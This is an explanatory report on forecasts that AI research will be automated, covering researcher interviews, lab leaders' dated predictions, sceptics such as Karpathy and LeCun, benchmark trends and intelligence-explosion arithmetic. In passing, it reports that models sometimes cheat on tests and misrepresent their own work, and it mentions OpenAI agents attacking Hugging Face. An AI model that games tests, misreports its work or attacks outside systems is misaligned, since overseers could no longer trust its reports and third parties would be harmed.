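The eleven current and former lab staff in Field and colleagues' study were all research scientists, whereas a company-wide poll would also include employees in areas such as sales and finance. The study's participants came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, universities and elsewhere. Field and colleagues combined the labs' answers to protect participants' identities, so readers cannot compare one lab with another.

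The researchers invited 182 people, and 25 of them, about one in seven, agreed to an interview. Seven of the 25 had written papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and eight came from conference workshops on related subjects. The other ten came through other participants or professional contacts, many of them made at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. The interviewers sought out contrarians and asked participants to suggest people who had thought deeply about the subject or would disagree with them. Even so, the sample probably leans towards people who take the automation of AI research seriously, because those who dismiss the idea are less likely to write a paper about it or agree to discuss it for an hour.

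Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and began with a question about whether and how the participant expected AI to automate AI research. Most current lab researchers saw a clear path to automation and thought steady improvements to existing methods would be enough. Academics and former lab researchers were more divided, and several academics saw major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. People from nonprofits and other companies mostly expected serious obstacles.

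Where people worked did not reliably predict their views. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, which he described as a huge search through the choices that affect how well a model performs, while a current lab scientist said a "quantum leap" might still be necessary.

The lab group's agreement about the path is compatible with the wide disagreement over timelines that Field and colleagues also found. Two scientists may agree that no breakthrough is needed, but one may expect the remaining work to take two years and the other ten, because building enough computing power takes time.

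The closest any lab scientist came to giving a date in these interviews was an estimate based on METR's time horizons, which came up in four of them. Participants said AI could do software tasks of one to two hours at the time. One lab scientist said that if the trend held, "you can put it on a calendar", and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away. Counting from the late summer of 2025, five doublings would end in spring 2027 if each took four months, and around the end of 2028 if each took eight. Forty hours is only a working week, far less than the year-long horizon that Kokotajlo thinks AC requires.

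Optimists and sceptics mostly expected the same sequence of events. Seventeen of the 25 participants described AI that first speeds up programming, then takes on parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. In 15 interviews, participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard. A PhD student argued that this skill would be very hard to automate, because even experts with decades of experience struggle with it and AI models tend to learn what is typical rather than what is exceptional.

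One lab scientist was more hopeful. In this scientist's view, models must first pass certain thresholds, such as being able to evaluate and rank their own answers, which they couldn't do until recently. After that, the time people spend checking and directing would no longer hold research back. So a good part of the dispute about dates is about whether models will learn to judge ideas with more training or whether current methods can't teach them to.

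Interviewees named computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. One lab scientist saw no limit except perhaps data, which they thought determines how far self-improvement can go. Another, who expected only gradual change, thought self-improvement had already begun.

Participants also said what evidence would change their minds. Eight named coding ability, and one professor's example was 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Five named demonstrations that AI could do research by itself, such as discovering a new algorithm or training a model. Three named large productivity gains, and a nonprofit researcher set the threshold at a tenfold gain. It would be worth asking the same 25 people which of these they think have happened since, and whether they changed their minds.

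The difference between lab and university researchers also reflects what they can comfortably discuss at work. All the lab participants said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement with colleagues and that their leaders encouraged this. A PhD student said that academics who raise such ideas risk looking like crackpots, and a professor said that academic culture treats a lack of criticism as a lack of knowledge. Sceptical interviewees said that labs answer to investors and so have a reason to overpromise. Researchers in both settings have incentives to favour a particular answer, so neither group's view is a neutral baseline for judging the other's.

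The counts in these interviews are approximate. Field sorted the participants' statements into themes without a second person to check the sorting. For the charts that group people by opinion, Anthropic's model Claude classified each transcript. Some totals don't quite agree. In one passage all but one participant accept that AI could improve itself autonomously, while in another two clearly dismiss the idea. Moving one lab participant to a different category changes a category's share by nine percentage points among current and former staff combined, and by 14 among current staff alone.

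Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their strongest research systems to themselves. Under Claude's stricter classification, only half of the 20 people with a clear view expected this, and a fifth expected public release. If the majority is right, surveys of lab staff will become more valuable over time, because fewer outsiders will be able to try the models on which insiders base their forecasts.

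### Earlier interviews and smaller staff surveys

Two sets of interviews preceded these. In 2024, Owen asked eight researchers how the tasks in AI research differ and when AI would be able to do each of them. In a study for the research group Forethought, Leibowich and colleagues asked five researchers what would still slow progress if AI had fully automated AI research. These interviews still show which obstacles researchers had in mind at the time, but any forecast dates in them are too old to show what people at the labs think now.

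Anthropic has also asked its staff about their current work. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in 60% of their work. It then conducted more surveys and 17 interviews for its 2026 report on employment at the company. In the later surveys, according to Financial Express, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. These decisions may partly reflect forecasts, since managers who expected AI to stop improving soon would have less reason to cut back on hiring, but they could also reflect only what the tools can already do.

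Anthropic's system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of its new models, have included small staff surveys on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Staff judge a particular model instead of forecasting a date. Repeating the survey with the same wording for each new model would show whether staff think the milestone is getting closer, but a handful of answers per model is too few to detect anything except a large change.

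### Gaps in the evidence

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier lab to have published a poll of this kind. Without similar results from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, there is no way to tell whether 75% is typical of lab staff or specific to Anthropic. The interviews can't fill this gap because they include only seven current lab researchers, spread over several employers. Headlines about what "AI insiders" expect by 2030 usually refer to Anthropic staff.

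None of the published results gives a date for an automated AI researcher. Questions about a fixed year stop being informative once nearly everyone gives the same answer. When 91% of staff say that AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the figure doesn't distinguish those who expect it in 2027 from those who expect it in 2030, though the two groups would probably want very different things done in the meantime.

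A more useful question would name a milestone such as SAR, specify whether to assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and ask for the chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2035. The answers would give each person's approximate median and help identify people who think it may never happen. If the labs used the same wording and reported separate results for staff who train models, outsiders could compare companies and see whether the people closest to the work expect earlier or later dates than their colleagues. An outside organisation would be better placed than the labs to run the poll, since employees may hesitate to tell their employer that they doubt its plans.

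## The view that AI research will be automated by about 2028

Several leaders of frontier labs have named years for the automation of AI research, mostly 2027 or 2028, while the published staff polls include no such dates. OpenAI's date is a company target, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's figures are personal probabilities, and Google's leaders gave no date for full automation and mostly described how they work now. News reports often present these statements as one shared prediction.

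### What lab leaders have said

OpenAI has kept March 2028 as its date for an automated AI researcher since October 2025, but reporters disagreed from the start about whether it was a prediction or a deadline. The Information called it a prediction by Pachocki, while eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* treats it as a deadline that Altman laid out. A company can set a deadline it has only a modest chance of meeting in order to focus its staff. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards the automated researcher, but did not say how likely it was to meet the date.

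On the same day, Pachocki (2026) committed himself to less in *An Alien Mind*, which gives no date. He writes that internal results give him "a strong expectation that this speed of progress could be sustained" into recursive self-improvement, and that AI systems are likely to increasingly drive their own development over the next few years. He says OpenAI concentrates on this because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, so the target partly reflects competition. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reports that Pachocki's goal is "a whole research lab in a data center".

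In May 2026, Clark (2026) put the chance of "no-human-involved" AI research by the end of 2028 at 60% or more in *Import AI 455*. He meant an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor without help. He gave 30% for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He did not expect it in 2026. He thought AI might first train a successor to a small model, because the largest models cost far more and take the work of many people.

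In October he moved his forecast earlier, writing "I now think it's more likely we'll see full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). Headlines saying his forecast had moved a year earlier may overstate the change. In May he gave about a 30% chance to 2028 and nearly as much to 2027, so a shift of a few percentage points between the two years would be enough to support his statement. He may instead have meant that the chance by the end of 2027 had passed 50%, which would be a much bigger change. The remarks NDTV quotes include no new percentages.

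In a lecture that month, Clark also said that "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He was talking about AI speeding up scientific discovery, which he thinks has begun. That doesn't mean he thinks AI can already build its own successor, though a reader who saw only the lecture headline might conclude that he does.

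Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The company was citing its chief executive, Amodei, and meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel laureates in most disciplines. Such a system could presumably do AI research too. Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held something like this forecast. The company was more guarded in a June 2026 account of its progress, which Clark co-wrote. It called recursive self-improvement "not inevitable", and its timeline dated the point when AI closes the loop "20XX?". Amodei's call for a slower pace in September suggests that he still thinks it could come soon, but he was arguing about policy and didn't update his 2025 dates.

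Google's leaders took up the subject later. The newsletter writer therandomarchivist reports, in a piece titled *2027*, that co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases and that he expected more of this over the next twelve months. Pichai was forecasting faster work and did not claim that Google's researchers would become unnecessary. Brin's description also included researchers, so both men were using the term loosely.

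Researchers below executive level mostly speak anonymously, as did the lab scientists Field and colleagues interviewed, most of whom saw a clear path to automation. Weston and Foerster (2025), two Meta researchers who wrote under their own names, were more cautious. They wrote in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that AI's self-improvement "may take time to fully achieve".

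### Longer tasks

People who expect AI research to be automated by about 2028 argue that AI can handle longer tasks each year and already writes most of the labs' code. They also argue that computers can check much of the output of AI research, which makes it easier to train AI to do that research, and that nobody has yet found a barrier that would stop the improvement before AI can do the whole job. Clark gives the most complete version of this argument and says he relies mainly on public information, while Pachocki cites results that outsiders can't see.

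Clark lists the 50% time horizons of each year's best models, which rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours early in 2026. Anthropic cites the same trend and says the horizon is doubling about every four months. It says that if this continues, in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks.

Extending that line shows why so many forecasts fall around 2028. If twelve hours in early 2026 doubles every four months, it reaches a working month (160 hours) in spring 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in summer 2028. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long research projects at mid-2028. Pachocki and Clark are among the paper's 22 authors. The date depends heavily on the doubling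 time, since at the earlier pace of seven months the same line reaches a working year only in 2030.

The main objection is that research requires more than completing long tasks. A test task comes with a goal and a way to tell whether the model has reached it, whereas a researcher has to decide along the way whether the project is still worth doing. OpenAI's data on its own researchers show that AI agents still need guidance, with over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed in the six months to July 2026 needing at least one human intervention.

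Clark replies that much of a researcher's work consists of jobs that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, and that AI can already do them. This is a good argument that AI will save researchers a lot of time, but it doesn't show that AI can replace them, since somebody still has to break the project into those jobs and decide what to do when one fails.

### Code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025, and that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. At OpenAI, the median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August 2026, at the prices outside customers pay, and agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. As eWeek points out, the OpenAI figures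 measure how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

More code doesn't necessarily mean better models. OpenAI concedes that such figures are hard to interpret and that a failure anywhere in the research process can delay the rest. It also says its computing power has grown a lot, which would have let its staff run more experiments even without AI agents.

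Clark answers that AI research is mostly engineering. In his account, researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally. He thinks AI may already be able to automate all of AI engineering, so even fairly uncreative systems could improve themselves, though more slowly than creative ones.

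Clark relies most on this part of the argument, which sets a much lower standard. An AI system that built a slightly better successor by making everything a little bigger would meet that standard. It would fall well short of the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose research judgement must be about as good as the best human researcher's. A lab with such a system might also be at a disadvantage if a competitor's people had the next big idea.

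OpenAI has some evidence that the other obstacles are shrinking too. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them, because coding agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting.

### Results that a computer can check

Chan and colleagues argue that AI companies may automate their own research before most other work, because nearly all of that research happens on computers, many results have clear measures of success, and the companies know their own working methods well. A model can change a training program, measure whether the program runs faster, and learn from the result within minutes, while a biologist may wait weeks for an experiment whose result may still be ambiguous.

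AI has improved quickly on tests of this kind, as Clark's examples show.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun a published paper's code and answer questions about the results (CORE-Bench, hardest tasks) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Compete in 75 past machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Make the training of a small language model run faster (Anthropic's test) | 2.9 times as fast, May 2025 | 52 times as fast, April 2026 |

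Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to make the training program in its test four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the program was, so a 52-fold speedup doesn't mean that AI could speed up a frontier lab's own training by nearly as much. In a different test in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cut the training time of a small model by about 43%, making training about 1.75 times as fast, according to therandomarchivist. Astra was the first model that OpenAI released to customers with a "High" rating for self-improvement under its safety policy.

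AI did less well at fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. In April 2026 the best systems scored 25% to 28% on PostTrainBench, a test of this skill, while models fine-tuned by people at the labs scored 51%. Those people were some of the best in the field, so reaching about half their score is impressive, but the systems are still far from replacing them.

Critics usually argue that the checkable parts of research are the easy ones. A result on a small model may not hold for a large one, and testing it at full scale is extremely expensive. Pachocki, who expects the trend to continue, acknowledges that current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than others. Models sometimes learn to cheat on tests, and Chan and colleagues note that models misrepresent their own work. In one Anthropic experiment, a team of AI agents beat a human-designed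 method on an AI safety problem, but the gain did not carry over to a production model.

Clark replies that most of the benchmarks he cites began with weak results like this and improved dramatically within a year or so. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that better research could improve these predictions. But they say more data is needed to settle whether small experiments are enough, and the labs have most of that data.

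### Choosing what to try

Even if AI carries out every experiment perfectly, someone has to choose the experiments. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic named research taste and alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) as the hardest parts for AI. Turing Post also lists choosing worthwhile problems and checking results reliably among the parts that remain difficult.

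Pachocki's answer is scaling, the practice of training models with ever more computing power. He describes new algorithms as "largely" discoveries "along the path of scaling", and says that important ones tend to come from people with access to more computing power. If he is right, good taste matters less than it seems, because a lab that runs enough experiments will find the good ideas anyway. But the labs with the most computing power also hire many of the best researchers, so their discoveries may be due as much to talent as to computing power.

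Clark's case in May that AI could also become creative was weak, as he more or less admitted. A team of mathematicians had tried a Google model on about 700 open problems, and it produced 13 solutions, one of which the team thought was interesting. He also considered it a mildly bad sign that no more impressive example had replaced Move 37, a surprising move that Google DeepMind's Go program had played ten years earlier.

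By October he had better evidence, including new mathematical results and TasteVal, a test from P-Zero Research. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) describes the test. The researchers gave 20 AI models eight problems from AI development, such as selecting training data. Each model proposed experiments, the same coding agent ran them for every model, and the model interpreted the results and proposed more. The researchers compared the models with the best attempts of 24 specialists who had worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

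Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the human result with less than half as much computing power for its experiments. On this measure, the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, a sixteenfold gain in a year, after doubling only every 14 months before that. The three-month figure impressed Clark. But measured by the quality of the final result for a fixed budget, the doubling time was still 14.6 months, which is less than a twofold gain in a year.

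TasteVal is more relevant to the objection than coding tests are, since models had to decide which experiment to run next. But they were given the problems, which had quick, checkable results, and the specialists may not have been as good as the most experienced researchers at the labs. So TasteVal is good evidence that AI is learning to plan experiments on a given problem. It is little evidence of whether AI could choose a research direction that proves fruitful a year later, which is what the best human researchers are paid to do.

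Clark's forecast is consistent with this gap because he doesn't think radical new ideas are necessary. A forecast that AI will replace the best researchers, however, depends on AI improving at choosing research directions as quickly as at planning experiments.

### Whether progress then becomes explosive

People who expect automation by about 2028 differ on what will happen next. Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the speed, if anything, "will accelerate further". Pachocki expects jumps in ability "of equal or larger magnitude" compared with those of the past three years, which could mean steady or faster progress. A lab scientist told Field and colleagues that "singularity" was a good word because the scientist couldn't see what would happen after AI began improving itself so quickly. Academics in the same interviews were more doubtful about explosive growth.

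Chan and colleagues examine an intelligence explosion, in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. Whether better software alone could cause one depends largely on the returns to research effort, which they call r. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total research done so far doubles AI's capacity for research r times. If r is 1.5, the next doubling of the total takes twice as much work, but the AI workforce is about 2.8 times as large (2 to the power of 1.5), so it takes only about 71% as long. Each doubling is then faster than the one before. If r is 0.8, the workforce grows only about 1.7 times, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time.

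They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. The estimates are very uncertain, and they come from a period when people did the research.

Computing power and training time could well hold progress back too. If the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. A large training run can take three months or more, which limits how often a lab can produce a new generation, although it can keep improving a model after the main run. Chan and colleagues, in a paper Pachocki and Clark signed, conclude that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for, but they don't predict one.

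People could also choose to stay involved. Weston and Foerster want labs to aim for AI that does research with people, which they think is safer and easier to achieve than AI that improves itself. Pachocki also wants people to stay involved, but says that ensuring this is harder than building an automated researcher. Competition adds to the difficulty. A professor told Field and colleagues that once people become the bottleneck, companies will try to remove them "by all means".

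## The view that it will take much longer

Some researchers who have worked at the frontier labs expect the automation of AI research to take a decade or more, or to matter less than Clark and Pachocki think. Press reports tend to merge three different claims. Some sceptics think today's methods, mainly large language models (LLMs), cannot produce an automated AI researcher. Others think these methods can, but expect that making the systems reliable will take years. A third group expects automation fairly soon but doubts that it will speed up AI progress much, and so could accept Clark's dates.

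Most of the well-known statements date from 2025, before the 2026 models existed, and several of the people who made them have since changed jobs.

### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, which Fortune (2025) called a sobering assessment. He had left OpenAI in 2017 to lead work on self-driving software at Tesla, and later returned for about a year. When he made the forecast, he was working at Eureka Labs, an education company he started in 2024.

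Karpathy was thinking of an agent that a company would hire in place of an employee or intern. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that companies couldn't do this yet because agents lacked too many abilities. For example, they were poor at using a computer and couldn't learn on the job. He suspects that people turn the day's experiences into lasting knowledge while they sleep. LLMs do nothing similar, so each session starts from the same point, whatever the model worked out in the last one.

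Karpathy had just spent more than a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small chatbot. Coding agents handled the routine parts well but not the core. Nanochat trains on eight chips that must constantly share their results, and Karpathy had written his own routine for this. The agents kept trying to replace it with the standard tool, which most code on the internet uses. He concluded that they were not very good at writing code that nobody had written before, and that building new models requires this kind of code.

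He is also critical of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that labs use to train agents. A model may attempt a maths problem a hundred times, and training then strengthens every step of the attempts that reached the right answer, including any wrong turns along the way. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". If he is right, the problem should be worst for long tasks such as research projects, where a single result is used to judge thousands of steps.

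Patel asked why this should take ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy said he based his estimate on 15 years of watching predictions in the field: "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade". Some of that experience came from his own failures. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, years before there were good language models to build it on. It pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward to learn from. He thinks the field has repeatedly tried to build complete agents too early.

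### Karpathy and the *AI 2027* forecasters

Karpathy responded to the core of the *AI 2027* scenario through Patel, not in a direct debate with the *AI 2027* team. Patel, who had interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander in April 2025, asked Karpathy to imagine a million copies of himself inside a lab, all looking for small improvements. Karpathy replied that the agents' weakness at new code was part of the reason his timelines were longer. *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, which had helped write the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, then compared the two sides.

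Kokotajlo and Karpathy drew different conclusions from similar evidence about coding tools. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast, he moved his median from 2028 to 2029 partly because METR had found that AI assistants might be making experienced programmers slower. Karpathy had much the same experience with nanochat, and took it as one of several signs that about ten years of work remained.

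The two men disagree about what a failure means. To someone who expects exponential growth, a disappointing result means a short delay. If agents can handle tasks only a quarter as long as a forecaster had believed, and that length doubles every six months, the forecast is two doublings, or one year, too early. Karpathy thinks agents lack some abilities altogether, such as learning on the job. The trend in task length is little help in estimating how long it takes to invent a missing ability, so he relied on how long such things had taken during his career.

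Kokotajlo had already objected to this way of reasoning in 2025, when he was asked about a similar forecast by Jason Wei, then at OpenAI. He answered that Wei listed bottlenecks everyone knew about without explaining why they added up to a decade instead of a month or a century. He could fairly have said the same of Karpathy. The AI Futures Project does put numbers on the bottlenecks, which makes its reasoning easier to check, but some of those numbers are also judgements.

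The two sides were also closer than the headlines suggested. Karpathy described his timelines as five to ten times as long as those at a San Francisco AI party, which implies that the guests expected AGI in one to two years. Kokotajlo's median was about four years away at the time, and Lifland's, 2032, was about seven. Karpathy's estimate of a decade was less than one and a half times as long as Lifland's.

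Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. In February 2026 he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post quoted in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026). In March he left an agent to tune nanochat, the project on which agents had been so little use, for about two days. He had already spent months tuning his training setup by hand, but the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that improved the model. The forecasters who had extended the trend were more accurate about coding than Karpathy was.

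The results of tuning are easy to measure, though. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* quotes Karpathy as telling researchers to take themselves out of the loop wherever results can be measured this easily. He did not expect the gains to carry over smoothly to other work: "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic. According to *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (Buntz, 2026), his job is to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the large training runs that give a model its core abilities. He does not seem to have given a new date for AGI. But in October he wrote that people with the most advanced AI could do in weeks what had taken experienced professionals years, and that a small group was experiencing "the vertigo of the curve going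 vertical". According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he thought most professionals still saw only a modest benefit.

These remarks are hard to reconcile with a decade-long wait. They also came from an employee of a company preparing to sell shares. Karpathy himself had said in March, when he was still independent, that lab staff face pressure over what they say in public, but that the judgement of people outside the labs inevitably starts to drift. His own forecast from outside the labs missed a change in coding agents that was about two months away.

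### Sutskever and LeCun

Karpathy expects that in ten years AI will probably still consist of giant neural networks that learn much as today's do. Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun doubt that the current approach can go far enough.

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, when he left to found Safe Superintelligence, a research company he now leads. In a podcast interview in November 2025, he said that AI able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away. He expected the current approach to keep improving but to stall before then, because models generalise much worse than people. They can do very well on a test and then fail at an ordinary task that seems to need the same skill.

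This was notable because Sutskever had been one of the leading believers in scaling. He also has a stake in the answer, since his company needs a better approach to catch up with labs that have far more computing power. His range, 2030 to 2045, starts before Lifland's 2025 median and is so wide that it conflicts with few other forecasts. He appears not to have revised it. Clark lists Safe Superintelligence among the companies with senior signatories to a 2026 statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. Someone who thinks AGI could be five years away has reason to support such a request, so this is weak evidence of whether his dates have changed.

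LeCun won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. He then founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds AI meant to learn how the physical world behaves. For years, at Meta and since, he has argued that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence, because predicting text does not teach a system to understand the world, remember and plan as people and animals do. He does not seem to have changed his mind.

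Of the three, LeCun most clearly rejects today's methods, but his claim is about human-level intelligence in general. AI research is computer work, so LLMs might automate it without learning what a toddler knows about falling objects. They might then find the methods LeCun thinks are missing. He and Clark could therefore both be right, although LeCun would presumably say that research needs the kind of planning that LLMs lack.

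### Wei and other staff who expect gradual change

Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, published his forecast in a post on X at the end of June 2025. He expected AI to improve itself, but gradually, over many years and probably a decade. He argued that an AI system would not suddenly become able to train its successor well. Its first attempts would use time and computing power less efficiently than human researchers do. It would also improve faster in some areas than others. Even if an AI designed experiments several times better than the best people could, it would still have to wait for them to run.

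Wei moved to Meta soon afterwards and has apparently not withdrawn the forecast. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification* describes a talk at Stanford in which he made the related point that AI can be superhuman at competition maths and still struggle to translate Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and Canada.

Two of the current lab scientists whom Field and colleagues interviewed later that summer also expected undramatic change. One complained of an "all or nothing view", in which self-improvement doesn't exist today and then one day somebody gets it working, and thought automation would be more like an increase in the supply of labour. The other said that a lab might reach a threshold such as automated research and find it "not that big of a deal", and thought that labs would gain more by selling AI to other industries, whose work the labs know little about, than by trying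 to automate everything themselves. Because the interviews were anonymous, nobody outside the study can tell whether either scientist has changed their mind.

FutureSearch made a similar commercial argument in 2025, saying that rapid automation would require a lab to devote most of its resources to AI for its own use. It saw only Anthropic heavily emphasizing this. The argument is weaker now that OpenAI has made an automated researcher a central goal.

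| Who | Forecast | Employer at the time | Latest known employer | Revised since? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | October 2025: agents that could replace an employee in about a decade | Eureka Labs; earlier OpenAI and Tesla | Anthropic | Yes on coding agents, but no new date |
| Sutskever | November 2025: AI that learns as well as a person in 5–20 years | Safe Superintelligence; earlier OpenAI | The same | Apparently not |
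| LeCun | LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence | Meta, until the end of 2025 | Advanced Machine Intelligence | Apparently not |
| Wei | June 2025: gradual self-improvement, probably over a decade | OpenAI | Meta | Apparently not |
| Two anonymous scientists | August–September 2025: gradual change | A frontier lab | Unknown | Unknown |

### Whether today's methods are enough

The results of 2026 have most weakened the claim that current methods cannot produce anything new. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Sceptics can reasonably ask how much of the direction came from Alpoge, but they can no longer plausibly object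 that LLMs only repeat what they have read.

Anthropic also claims that its Mythos model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Mythos wrote nearly all of the low-level code that runs the necessary calculations on the chips. This is close to the sort of work Karpathy said agents were bad at. But the claim comes from a video for investors, and Claude already ran on other companies' chips, so Mythos had working versions to adapt.

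A narrower version of the claim, limited to research tasks whose results are hard to check, remains plausible. Wei has proposed a "verifier's rule" that AI improves more easily at tasks whose results are easier to check. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei writes that it helps if a score closely matches the real quality of an answer and if a computer can rank many answers to the same problem. Formal proofs and the tuning of small models are easy to check, but the choice of a research direction is not, and TasteVal did not test it. In May, The Decoder noted that no AI system had yet produced a paradigm shift comparable to the transformer.

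### Whether reliability will take years

Karpathy's experience at Tesla provides the best argument that reliability takes a long time. In the same interview with Patel, he said that a self-driving demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the start, and that getting to 99% takes about as much work again, as does getting from there to 99.9%.

Small error rates matter more in long projects. Suppose a research project has 100 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the project about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will complete it about 90% of the time. A system that looks nearly perfect on short tasks may therefore still need years of work before it can do long ones unsupervised.

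Evidence from inside the labs supports this view. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that AI has an 80% success rate on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The best model on METR's tests managed tasks of about four hours at the same success rate.

However, AI research may need less reliability than driving does, because researchers can discard a failed experiment, but a driver can't undo a crash. Karpathy's agent threw away about 97% of the changes it tried on nanochat, and the experiment still succeeded because each failure used few resources and was easy to detect. This reasoning doesn't apply to the largest training runs or to results that look right but are wrong.

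People would have to catch those errors, and Karpathy now worries that they can't keep up. In October he pointed out that investigators were still working out what OpenAI's agents had done in their attack on the AI company Hugging Face months earlier, and that mathematicians might need a long time to get through 722 manuscripts by an OpenAI model. The view that reliability will take years has held up better than the view that today's methods can't do the job, although the sudden improvement in coding agents in December 2025 suggests that reliability can sometimes improve quickly.

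### Whether automation will speed up progress

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who doesn't work at a frontier lab, argued in September 2026 that even complete automation of research tasks would not cause a sudden jump. He cites software engineering as a precedent, since many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will end up with similar ideas. Nathan Lambert likewise accepts in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that AI is transforming research jobs, but he doesn't expect a fast takeoff.

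An experiment by Karpathy suggests that better algorithms alone may not be enough. He rebuilt a neural network for reading handwritten digits that LeCun had published in 1989, and halved its error rate using algorithms developed over the following 33 years. To improve it further, he needed ten times as much training data and much more computation. If progress depends about equally on algorithms, data and hardware, AI researchers that mainly produce better algorithms will eventually have to wait for more data and better hardware.

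He went further in 2025, predicting that AGI would blend into the roughly 2% annual economic growth of the past 250 years. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary on the interview, calls this position indefensible, partly because it seems to deny the premise that AGI has arrived. The objection is fair, because a system that could do any employee's job would be a much bigger change than a better compiler, the comparison that came up in the interview.

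Evidence from Anthropic counts against the claim that automation will hardly speed up AI progress. By October 2026 the company's progress had sped up to about 1.9 times its earlier rate, and METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks METR's evidence indicates that the company has already crossed that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

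The cause of the acceleration is still in dispute. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. Their analysis does not establish how much of it came from AI.

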